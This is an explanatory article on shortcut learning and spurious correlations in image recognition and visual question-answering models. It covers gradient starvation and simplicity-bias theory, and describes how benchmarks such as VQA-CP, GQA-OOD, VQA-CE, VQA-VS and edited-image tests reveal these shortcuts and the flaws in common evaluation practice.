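# Spurious correlations in vision and question-answering models, and causal attention and causal filters as remedies

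## Why models trained on benchmarks learn shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in a dataset but is not what makes the answer correct. Most photographs of cows show grass, so grass predicts "cow", but a cow on a beach is still a cow. Machine-learning models readily learn such patterns. Researchers usually train a model on a benchmark, a public collection of inputs paired with correct answers (labels), and then test it on other items from the same collection. A model that answers "cow" whenever an image contains grass can score very well on this test. It has learned a shortcut, a way of answering that relies on a spurious correlation, and it fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

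Shortcut learning is older than neural networks. In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof, but he was responding to unconscious signals from his trainer. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) opens with that case, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many more. In one, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

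### Three tasks

In image recognition, a model receives a photograph and returns one label from a list, such as "bird" for a photograph of a sparrow on a lawn.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph. Given a picture of green bananas and the question "What color are the bananas?", it should return "green". Most VQA models of the 2010s and early 2020s selected an answer rather than composing one. Teney and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that developers usually treat the task as a choice among a fixed set of a thousand or more candidates. The model scores each candidate and returns the one with the highest score.

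*Counterfactual VQA*, by Niu, Tang and colleagues, gives the example of a question about the colour of bananas, to which the typical wrong answer is "yellow". Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so a model can guess well from the question alone. This shortcut of answering an image question from its wording, without using the image, is called the language prior. Niu and colleagues point out that some influence of the wording is legitimate, since the words "what color" narrow the candidate answers to colours. The influence becomes a problem when the word "bananas" also determines which colour the model chooses.

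*Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) defines knowledge-graph question answering (KGQA) as finding the entities in a knowledge graph that answer a question. The graph is a set of triples, each of which links two entities by a relation. The search starts from an entity mentioned in the question, and the answer is usually several relations away. For "Who were Demeter's siblings?", an example in *Reward on Path* (2026), the right path follows a "siblings" relation from Demeter to a node that records the sibling relationship, and then continues to Zeus. Wrong paths can also reach right answers. For "Which countries border Spain", an example in *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025), a path through the shared currency reaches Portugal, which is correct. The same path could as easily reach Finland, which does not border Spain. *STAR* (2026) finds that existing systems tend to favour paths whose wording resembles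 the question.

### Average error and the easy cue

Training works the same way in all three tasks. For each training item, the model assigns a probability to the correct label, and the error is the negative logarithm of that probability. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average error over all items. Because the error depends only on the probability of the correct label, any cue that raises this probability lowers the error, whether it is the shape of the cow or the grass.

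A network can learn the wrong cue even when a perfect one is available. In a set of 1,000 animal images with two possible labels, for example, the background colour might agree with the label in 950 images and the animal's shape in all 1,000. Shape is harder to detect because the network must first combine information from many pixels. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, the strength of each image's influence on training equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label a probability of 0.5. A network that has learned only the background minimizes its loss by giving 0.95 to the label that the background indicates.

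| | Untrained network | Network that has learned the background |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from each of the 950 ordinary items | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pull from each of the 50 exceptions | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Total pull towards using the background | 450 | 0 |
| Total pull towards using the shape | 500 | 95 |

At the start, the network is pulled about equally towards the background and the shape, so it first learns whichever cue is easier to read. Learning the background cuts the average error from 0.69 to 0.20 and the pull towards the shape by four fifths. Items whose background matches the label now produce almost no error. Each exception pulls nineteen times as hard as one of these items, but a training batch of 20 contains only one exception on average. If the background matched the label in every item, there would be no exceptions, and the errors would shrink towards zero without the network ever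 learning the shape.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. Pezeshki and colleagues later produced it in a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to work, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, several standard remedies against overfitting and a different optimiser all failed to make it use the vertical position as well. The researchers add that starvation isn't always harmful, because ignoring weaker cues can protect against overfitting if the dominant cue also holds in the data the model is later used on.

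The most complete account so far of how networks come to favor the easy cue is mathematical. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, and it disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the items. In the example above, λ is 0.05.

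They find that the cue grows first, and exponentially fast. The proper feature also grows by a constant factor per step early in training, but the cue has a head start of a factor of about the square root of *d*. Soon the network's predictions follow the cue entirely. Its errors on ordinary items are then small, so it has little left to learn from, and the proper feature nearly stops growing. If exceptions are rare enough (λ must shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer), accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary items and to zero on exceptions. This takes roughly the amount of training that would be enough to learn the proper feature if the cue were absent.

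When exceptions make up a fixed and large enough share of the data, the network does eventually learn the proper feature, though LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with simulations and a simplified one-neuron calculation, not a full proof. By their formula, if the proper feature starts at a strength of 0.01, cutting the exceptions from 5% to 1% of the data makes the network take about three times as long to learn it, and cutting them to 0.1% makes it take more than twenty times as long. Even then, only some neurons come to carry the proper feature, while others go on carrying the shortcut.

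This theory covers small networks trained on artificial data, and it assumes that one cue is simpler than the other. What makes a cue easy in practice is less settled. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) suggests that a cue is easy when it accounts for much of the variation between images. In a set of handwritten digits where 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high ones are green, colour accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and networks learn it early. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies images in which texture determines the label. The networks tend to learn from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth changes across the image), even though the many fine-grained components predict the label better.

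It is still unclear how absolute this preference is. In a well-known 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues built each training image from a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, either of which predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained, including larger networks and ensembles, relied on the digit alone, and replacing the vehicle had no effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task with an analysis that treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. It finds that networks can generally attend to the vehicle, which suggests that the preference is closer to a strong default than a law.

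### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from the way annotators work. For the first large VQA dataset, people wrote questions while looking at the image, so they tended to ask about things they could see. They rarely asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture without one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a model can answer "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a ..." and be right 87% of the time, without reading the rest of the question or using the image. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many".

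Other cues come from how people take and select photographs. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines training images in which most of the birds are on the ground. The popular VQA datasets use photographs from Flickr, and Teney and colleagues note that a surprising number show people surfing or playing Wii.

A third source of shortcuts is the uneven frequency of things in the world itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* that there are more red apples than green ones, and more people standing than dancing. Even a perfectly representative sample would reproduce these frequencies, so a model trained on it could still learn to guess from them.

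### Why more data of the same kind does not remove them

Ten times as many photographs, collected in the same way, contain ten times as many birds on the ground, so the share of exceptions stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, and Yang and colleagues argue that scale can worsen the problem. In the data used to pre-train one vision-language model, "sport" appears with "man" 213 times as often as with "screen". After pre-training, the model attended to a wrong region for a question about the sport being shown on a screen, although it had attended to the correct one before.

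Taken as a general rule, though, the claim that size does not help is too strong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description has two parts:

total length = *L* + *N* × *D*

The total description length is *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training items, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per item needed to correct the model's predictions. A simple shortcut has a small *L* and a larger *D*. As *N* grows, *ND* comes to make up most of the total, and at some point the more complex and more accurate model gives the shorter total.

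In the example with the 950 ordinary items, predicting from the background alone requires 0.29 extra bits per item, and predicting from the shape requires none. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 35,000 items. That limit would rise to about 124,000 if the background were right in 99% of cases, and there would be no limit if it were always right.

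Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on coloured digits, using training sets of different sizes. The sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976. But more data could also hurt. When the researchers added small watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate size. With still more data, the networks switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in any new setting. The theory assumes neatly separate features, which real photographs seldom have, so it can't yet be used to calculate the right training set size for a real benchmark.

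A more direct way to reduce shortcut learning is to change the share of exceptions, the training items that a shortcut fails to solve. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) varied only this share in sets of questions about written passages, keeping the size of the training set fixed (at 5,000 items in one case). With enough exceptions, models did about equally well on items the shortcut solved and items it didn't. The shortcuts that were easiest to learn needed the smallest share of exceptions, while for harder ones, adjusting the share was not enough. "More data" is therefore an ambiguous remedy, because data in which the shortcut fails more often can help a good deal but is different in kind from the original data.

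### How attention settles on a cue

Many image and question-answering models contain attention, a component that selects which parts of the input to use. It works with three kinds of vectors (lists of numbers). A query represents what the model currently needs, for example the content of the question. Each part of the input, such as a region of the photograph, has a key, against which the model compares the query, and a value, which holds the information that the region can pass on. The comparison is a dot product, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

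weight of region *i* = exp(*q* · *kᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *kⱼ*)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If a photograph has two regions, a bird and the ground, and their dot products with the query are 0 and 2, then the bird receives a weight of 0.12 and the ground 0.88. The later layers therefore receive mostly information about the ground.

Ordinary training doesn't mark relying on a shortcut as a mistake. The labels give the right answer, but almost no dataset records which region the answer should come from. Training adjusts the weights only through their effect on the final error, so they follow whatever bias the data contain, as Yang and colleagues stress. In their example, a captioning model trained on many pictures of a person riding a horse learns to produce "riding" by linking the person to the horse. Given a picture of a person driving a horse-drawn carriage,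 it still links the person to the horse, ignores the carriage and writes "riding".

*QUEST* (2026) traces one numerical reason that attention models learn shortcuts. In its toy task, a single element of the input holds the answer, and in some samples that element also carries a biased cue. Successful models exceeded 90% accuracy on both training and test data, while models that relied on the cue reached 50–80% in training and only about 20–40% on the test. In the failed models, the keys of the biased elements had kept growing longer. Since a dot product grows with the length of the key, a very long key can draw weight from many different queries, and attention then goes to the biased element whenever the cue is present.

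Relying on the background can even raise a benchmark score. Wang and colleagues compared an image-recognition network with and without an attention module. Attention improved accuracy on test photographs that resembled the training photographs, even though the attention weights for bird photographs were often on the ground rather than the bird. On photographs with unusual combinations of object and background, the network with attention did worse than the one without, for example labelling a bear on the ground as a bird.

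### What an ordinary test cannot reveal

The first comparison is an in-distribution test, which uses data drawn in the same way as the training data. Most benchmarks work like this because their makers randomly split one collection into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same spurious correlations, so the network that uses only the background scores 95% on the test, which many developers would consider a good result.

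Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to classify drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could distinguish them in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on an in-distribution test, so the test score can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

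Moving the shapes made the test out-of-distribution, meaning that irrelevant cues relate to the labels differently than in the training data. In the background example, suppose the background agrees with the label in only half of the test images. The shortcut then scores 50%, and the shape rule still scores 100%. The best-known test of this kind for VQA is VQA-CP, which redistributes the questions of an existing dataset so that the usual answers differ between training and test. Someone must decide beforehand which cues count as irrelevant, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

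### Confounders and interventions

A low score on such a test shows that a model relies on something it should not, but it does not explain why the bird and the ground are correlated. The usual explanation is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. The place where a photographer stands influences both which animals appear in the picture and what lies behind them, so across thousands of photographs one predicts the other. Wang and colleagues treat this context as the confounder in image recognition. For image captions, Yang and colleagues name as the confounder a piece of common knowledge, that people ride horses, which shapes both the scenes people photograph and the objects in them.

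An intervention breaks the link by setting one variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, someone could photograph every kind of animal against every kind of background, choosing the background at random. The background would then not predict the animal, and a model trained on those pictures would gain nothing by using it. Adjustment formulas from causal theory estimate the result of such an experiment from observational data. They are attractive because the real experiment is expensive and sometimes impossible, since some combinations are hard to find, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a fish in the sky.

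## How to test an image question-answering model for shortcuts

A developer who suspects a VQA model of using shortcuts can't photograph every object in every setting to check, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work.

### Taking the image away

The easiest test is a question-only baseline, a model trained on the questions and answers without the photographs. Its correct answers are guesses based on the wording. When Goyal and colleagues trained such a model on the original VQA dataset, it scored 48.21%. Adding image features to the same kind of network raised the score only to 54.40%. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.36%, so the question-only model reached about four fifths of MCB's score.

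This baseline shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a model that also receives the photographs uses it. To test that, one can give the trained model each question with an unrelated photograph and count how often its answer stays the same. The baseline also misses shortcuts that use the image, such as answering "tennis" whenever a racket is visible.

### Two images for every question

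A model has a harder time guessing from the wording if the same question appears with different answers. To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed online workers a question, its photograph, its answer and the 24 most similar photographs in the collection. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as the original VQA dataset.

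Answers have to be balanced question by question. In the original data, "yes" is correct for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock", and "no" is correct for 69% of questions that begin "Is the man standing". Having equal numbers of "yes" and "no" across the whole dataset would leave both patterns intact.

Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced data. MCB's overall accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Training on the same amount of balanced data raised overall accuracy to 56.08%, and training on all of it raised it to 59.14%, though part of that last gain comes from having twice as many examples.

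The pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both photographs. HieCoAtt, an attention model, had an overall accuracy of 54.57% when trained on the balanced data, but it got both photographs right for only 17.7% of the pairs and gave the same answer twice for 49.4%. When trained on the original data, it got both right for 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer twice for 59.9%, so balancing helped only slightly.

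VQA v2 is only partly balanced. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable second photograph among the 24, for example because none showed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new photograph had the same majority answer as the old one. A question-only model trained on VQA v2 still scores 43.01%. Because the training and test sets have the same distribution, any language prior that survives the balancing helps a model on both.

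### Changing which answers are common

VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", removes that advantage. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by correct answer and by prefix (the first few words, which fall into 65 types). "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if the answer to both is "white", and to another if it is "black". They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. They also tried to make the training set cover the words needed in the test, and it covered 99% of the content words in the test questions. The resulting dataset has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

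A model that has learned to answer "white" to every question about colour scores poorly on VQA-CP. The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on VQA-CP. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's opening words scored 8.76%, down from 32.06%. It should have scored zero, but the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and minority answers earn some credit. Models that use the image also lost accuracy, with MCB falling from 59.71% to 36.33%.

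The ranking of the models also changed. On VQA v2, SAN, an attention model, scored slightly higher than NMN, a network that assembles itself from modules to suit the question (52.02% against 51.62%). On VQA-CP, NMN scored higher (27.47% against 24.96%), so a developer who had chosen by the VQA v2 score would have picked the model that relied more on the prior.

### The flaw in VQA-CP

VQA-CP became the standard test for language priors, and scores on it rose quickly. Teney and colleagues argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that much of this progress was illusory. For any given question prefix, answers that are common in training are generally rare in the test, and vice versa. For yes/no questions, this follows almost automatically from how the data is split. If the "yes" group for a prefix goes to training and the "no" group to the test, the best strategy is to give whichever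 answer was less common in training.

To show how much this helps, they wrote a simple program that ignores the photograph and reads only the question's prefix. It counts how often each answer occurs with that prefix in training, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. If training has 90 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, the weights are 1/90 and 1/10, so the program answers "no" 90% of the time. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method at the time. It scored 0.02% on the remaining questions, which VQA researchers call "other" and which cover things like colours, objects and sports. For these it had to choose among about 1,100 answers, and inverting the counts does not help to find the right one.

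A trained model can benefit in the same way. Teney and colleagues took UpDn (also called BUTD), a standard model that applies attention to detected objects, and always used its second-choice answer instead of its top one. Its yes/no accuracy on the VQA-CP test rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, and its overall score rose from 38.82% to 40.61%, but its accuracy on in-distribution questions fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

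No one would use such a model, but Teney and colleagues say that published methods exploit the same inversion, sometimes without their designers intending it. Many of these methods penalise answers that can be predicted from the question alone, and some even use the prefix labels that define the split. They would fail or need major changes if the bias had another source, such as the objects in the photographs.

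They also object to how researchers choose their models. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost everyone used the test set to adjust settings and decide when to stop training. Both choices have a very large effect on results for yes/no and number questions. Stopping at the best test score can therefore select a model that just happens to be guessing in the inverted direction at that point. An out-of-distribution test is supposed to simulate not knowing the new distribution, but tuning on the test set reveals it.

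The last criticism concerns how researchers checked in-distribution accuracy. They knew that a correction shouldn't ruin it, so they usually reported a score on VQA v2 as well. But they retrained on VQA v2 first, which produces a different model, and the answers in VQA v2 are balanced enough that there is little to invert. For example, on in-distribution yes/no questions held out from VQA-CP, the program that inverts its guesses scores 55.36%, while ordinary guessing from the training counts scores 70.10%. When both programs take their counts from VQA v2 instead, inverted guessing scores 64.11% and ordinary guessing 65.55%, so the damage is barely visible.

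### A correction that looks better than it is

The same paper contains a correction that is simple enough to take apart, the random-image regulariser. It starts from a trained UpDn model and continues training with an extra penalty. For each question in a batch, it adds a copy of that question with a photograph borrowed from another question. The borrowed photograph gives no evidence for the answer, so if the model still gives the correct answer a high probability, it is probably relying on the wording. The quantity to minimise is

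Σ loss(question, own image) + λ × Σ P(correct answer | question, random image)

where the first sum is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 the model trains as usual. The accuracies below are percentages.

| | Baseline | λ = 5 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP test, all questions | 38.82 | 51.15 | 55.37 |
| Yes/no | 42.98 | 75.06 | 83.89 |
| Number | 12.18 | 24.30 | 41.60 |
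| Other | 43.95 | 45.99 | 44.20 |
| In-distribution, all questions | 64.73 | 59.28 | 54.24 |
| In-distribution, other | 55.66 | 53.40 | 50.46 |
| After retraining on VQA v2, all questions | 59.93 | 59.22 | 57.24 |

In the top row, the model with λ = 12 beat the best published methods in the comparison, but the same model lost more than ten points on in-distribution questions. The usual check, run after retraining, shows a loss of less than three points.

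The yes/no score at λ = 12 is also suspiciously close to that of the inverted guessing program, and the form of the penalty explains why. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of the training questions with a certain prefix, and that with a random photograph the model gives "yes" a probability of *p* and "no" a probability of 1 − *p*. The average penalty is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This is 0.5 for a model that gives both answers equal probability, but only 0.1 for one that always answers "no". So when the image is uninformative, the regulariser pushes the model towards the rarer answer, which the VQA-CP test rewards, rather than towards uncertainty.

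A model can't gain much on "other" questions by inverting its prior, because they have hundreds of possible answers. Lowering the probability of "white" doesn't raise the probability of the right colour in particular. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other". Yes/no and number questions therefore account for about 11.2 of the 12.3 points gained at λ = 5, and about 16.5 of the 16.6 points gained at λ = 12.

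The remaining gain is the rise from 43.95% to 45.99% on "other" questions at λ = 5. Teney and colleagues interpret this kind of result as a sign of better generalisation. They got a similar gain when they trained on "other" questions alone, where λ = 4 raised accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95%. In both cases, accuracy on in-distribution questions of the same type fell by a little over two points, so whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often the model encounters unusual data.

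Even the two points are probably somewhat optimistic, because Teney and colleagues reported each model at the training epoch where its test accuracy was highest. They acknowledged that this was the common practice they were criticising. One reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* asked for a measure of statistical significance to show which differences in the main results were meaningful.

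### Selecting questions with rare answers

Ordinary data already contain exceptions to a language prior, so a developer can score those separately instead of creating an artificial split. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues did this in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020). They used GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from detailed descriptions of real photographs. They left the training set unchanged and built their test, GQA-OOD, by selecting from the existing evaluation questions.

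GQA already divides its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of a rose. For each group, Kervadec and colleagues measured how evenly the answers are spread:

normalised entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *d*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i* and *d* is the number of different answers. The normalised entropy is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 if one answer dominates. Only groups below 0.9 are kept. Within each group, an answer belongs to the "tail" if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer, and to the "head" otherwise. For example, a group with 80 red roses, 15 white and 5 blue has a normalised entropy of 0.56, so it is kept. The average count is about 33 and the limit is 40, so white and blue are in the tail and red is in the head.

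One experiment checked whether tail accuracy responds to bias by training UpDn separately on GQA's balanced training set and on the raw, more biased one. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 60.7% with the balanced set and 59.8% with the raw set. Tail accuracy, which covers only questions with rare answers, was 45.4% with the balanced set and 41.9% with the raw set. When the tail was narrowed to the rarest answers, the figures were 24.6% and 18.3%.

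Every model tested did worse on the tail than on the head. UpDn scored 42.1% on the tail and 49.1% on the head, and LXMERT, a larger model pre-trained on about nine million image-text pairs, scored 49.8% and 57.7%. Correction methods designed with VQA-CP in mind did not help. RUBi and Learned-Mixin, which both train the model alongside an estimate of what the question alone predicts, lowered UpDn's tail accuracy to 35.7% and 32.2%. Learned-Mixin had the highest VQA-CP score in the comparison, 52.0%, but one of the lowest tail accuracies.

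Kervadec and colleagues also tested a model that received a perfect list of the objects in each photograph instead of image features. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models rely on common answers partly because their visual input is poor. If so, improving that input might reduce the language prior more than any correction aimed at the prior itself. The test covered only one model and one dataset, though, and GQA's generated questions have a small vocabulary and regular grammar, so the result might be weaker on real questions.

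### Finding items on which simple rules fail

GQA-OOD identifies answers that are rare given the question. A model can also guess an answer from an object in the photograph, such as a racket. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) designed a test, VQA-CE (CE stands for "counterexamples"), to include shortcuts of this kind. The test has three steps.

One test for shortcuts starts by reducing every training item in VQA v2 to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the photograph, and the answer. An algorithm then searches for combinations of words and objects that predict an answer, much as retailers search for products that people buy together. It keeps a rule if the combination occurs in about eight or more training items and the predicted answer is right for at least 30% of them. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question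 contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training items it applied to, and for 99% of 291 validation items.

The search found about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combine words with objects. Dancette and colleagues then sorted the 214,354 validation questions. The "easy" set contains the 147,681 questions for which at least one matching rule gives the correct answer. Another 63,298 are counterexamples, for which every matching rule is wrong. One counterexample asks what sport field is in the background of a photograph with a racket in it, and the answer is soccer. No rule matched the remaining 3,375 questions.

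UpDn scored 63.52% overall, 76.69% on the easy questions and 33.91% on the counterexamples. Even a model that used no shortcuts would probably show some of this gap, because questions that no simple rule answers correctly are likely to be harder in other ways too. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. BLOCK scored slightly higher than UpDn overall (63.89%) but a point lower on the counterexamples, so its extra accuracy seems to come from using shortcuts more effectively. ViLBERT, which had learned from a large external set of captioned photographs, scored higher than UpDn both overall and on the counterexamples (39.24%).

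The seven correction methods tested changed UpDn's accuracy on the counterexamples by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. The largest gain came from the random-image regulariser, which improved the VQA-CP score by more than 15 points in the same comparison. Another method gained 0.45 points on the counterexamples but lost almost 15 on the easy questions.

The rules can also help diagnose a particular model. Dancette and colleagues compared each rule's answer with the model's predictions on all the validation questions the rule matched. One rule gives the answer "surfing" when the question includes the word "doing" and the image includes a man, a surfboard and a hand. UpDn and ViLBERT gave that answer every time the rule matched, even when the answer was wrong. This comparison gives a developer a list of suspected shortcuts to investigate, which a single accuracy score can't provide.

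Unlike VQA-CP, VQA-CE works on any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining. Dancette and colleagues left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP comparison because its pre-training had included balanced datasets. The same problem affects any model whose earlier training data overlap with the test data.

### Separating several kinds of shortcut

VQA-CE puts all its counterexamples into one set. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), which has nine shifted test sets to show which kinds of cue a model depends on. Four target cues in the question: its prefix, a keyword, a pair of keywords, and the prefix with a keyword. Two target an object or a pair of objects in the image, and three combine words with an object.

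To choose the keyword for a question, Si and colleagues compared how often each word occurs with the correct answer to how often the two would occur together by chance, and took the word with the highest ratio. They chose key objects in a similar way. They then grouped the questions by cue and selected rare answers using the same entropy and frequency limits as GQA-OOD. All nine sets come from a random quarter of the pooled VQA v2 data, which also serves as the in-distribution test. The training set is a random 70%, so it keeps the data's natural biases, and the remaining 5% is for validation.

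UpDn scored 65.20% on the in-distribution test and averaged 46.80% over the nine shifted sets. A version of Learned-Mixin raised UpDn's VQA-CP score from 41.57% to 52.01% but lowered these two scores to 56.89% and 45.85%. It gained about one point on the set that targets question prefixes and less than a point on the two sets that target objects, but scored lower on the other six. LXMERT scored below Learned-Mixin on VQA-CP, at 47.19%, but it averaged 53.70% over the shifted sets and beat UpDn and all its corrected versions on all nine.

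On GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS, the pre-trained models did better, and the corrections designed for VQA-CP made little difference or made results worse. The agreement is persuasive because the three tests select their questions differently, although VQA-VS borrows its definition of a rare answer from GQA-OOD. All three test older models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Pre-training also makes a model better at recognising things in general, so a higher score on rare answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies less on shortcuts. The gap between that score and its in-distribution score may be as large as before. On VQA-VS, the gap is 18.5 points for the pre-trained LXMERT and 18.4 for UpDn.

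The nine sets overlap. In the prefix set, 79% of the questions are also in the single-object set, because certain prefixes tend to go with certain objects ("who is" with a person, for example). A low score on one set therefore doesn't show for certain which cue the model relied on.

### Editing the photographs

The tests so far compare different questions, which may differ in difficulty as well as in cues. Changing one thing in a photograph and asking the same question again avoids that problem and comes closer to an intervention. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) built two sets of edited images this way, using a neural network that erases an object and fills in the background.

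In IV-VQA (IV for "invariant"), the erased object is irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. If the question is about the colour of a surfboard, the edit may remove the person. Agarwal and colleagues treated an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it or a synonym from a long list. They skipped objects that covered 10% or more of the photograph or overlapped much with a relevant object, and used only questions on which all ten annotators had agreed. In CV-VQA (CV for "covariant"), the question asks for a count and the edit removes one of the counted objects, so the answer should fall by one.

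They tested three models: a basic network without attention, an attention model and a modular network. All figures are percentages.

| | No attention | Attention | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images in IV-VQA | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Answer changed after an irrelevant object was removed | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Count did not fall by one | 81.4 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Count did not fall by one, after further training on real images | 83.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
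| Count did not fall by one, after further training that included edited images | 59.6 | 52.7 | 51.9 |

The attention model was the most accurate, but the modular network changed its answer less often. Some edits corrected a wrong answer. After a pink umbrella was removed, for example, the models correctly named the colour of a balloon that they had got wrong before. For the network without attention, 6.9% of all edits turned a wrong answer into a right one. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that random disturbances would do this in only 0.013% of cases, given 3,000 possible answers. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a wrong "yes" that changes will usually become a correct "no". Even so, the corrected balloon answer suggests that the umbrella had influenced the models.

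Faulty edits explain only a small part of the changed answers. Agarwal and colleagues showed three people 4,960 edited images that had changed at least one model's answer, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the original answer was still correct. The models may also be reacting to traces of the erasing, which is harder to rule out. The size of the erased object made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but a better control would be to repaint an empty patch of the same size and see how often the answer changes.

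Training on edited images helped most with counting. The failure rate fell by about 25 percentage points for each model, while accuracy on real counting questions changed by no more than half a point. Training on edits that removed irrelevant objects had a much smaller effect. For example, it reduced the share of the attention model's answers that changed from 7.53% to 7.09%, and lowered its accuracy by one point. In both cases the same network edited the training and test images, so some of the improvement may come from the models getting used to its edits. As with VQA-CP, a method that uses knowledge of how the test works has an advantage that it won't have elsewhere.

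### A checking procedure

To check whether a correction works, a developer should train one model and test it both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS allow this directly. For VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommend setting aside 8,000 random training questions as the in-distribution test. The developer should tune the uncorrected model just as carefully and give it the same two tests, or the comparison will favour the correction.

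Settings such as λ and the number of training epochs should be chosen on a separate validation set, but researchers disagree about what it should contain. Kervadec and colleagues provide one with the same kind of shift as their test set. Si and colleagues object that in practice nobody knows the shift beforehand, so they use ordinary in-distribution data. The choice can change whether a correction appears to help. In their experiments, a correction called SSL raised UpDn's average on the shifted sets by 0.24 points when they chose the model on the shifted test data and by 0.26 when they used shifted validation data, but lowered it by 1.18 points when they used in-distribution validation data.

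In-distribution data seem the fairer choice unless the developer knows what will change. But choosing the setting that scores highest on them won't work for every correction. When Teney and colleagues trained on "other" questions alone, in-distribution accuracy was highest at λ = 0, so a developer following this rule would have switched the regulariser off. A developer can instead decide in advance how much ordinary accuracy to give up. With a limit of one point, the developer would have chosen λ = 1 and gained 0.64 points on the shifted test, and with a limit of two points, could have used λ = 3 and gained 1.83.

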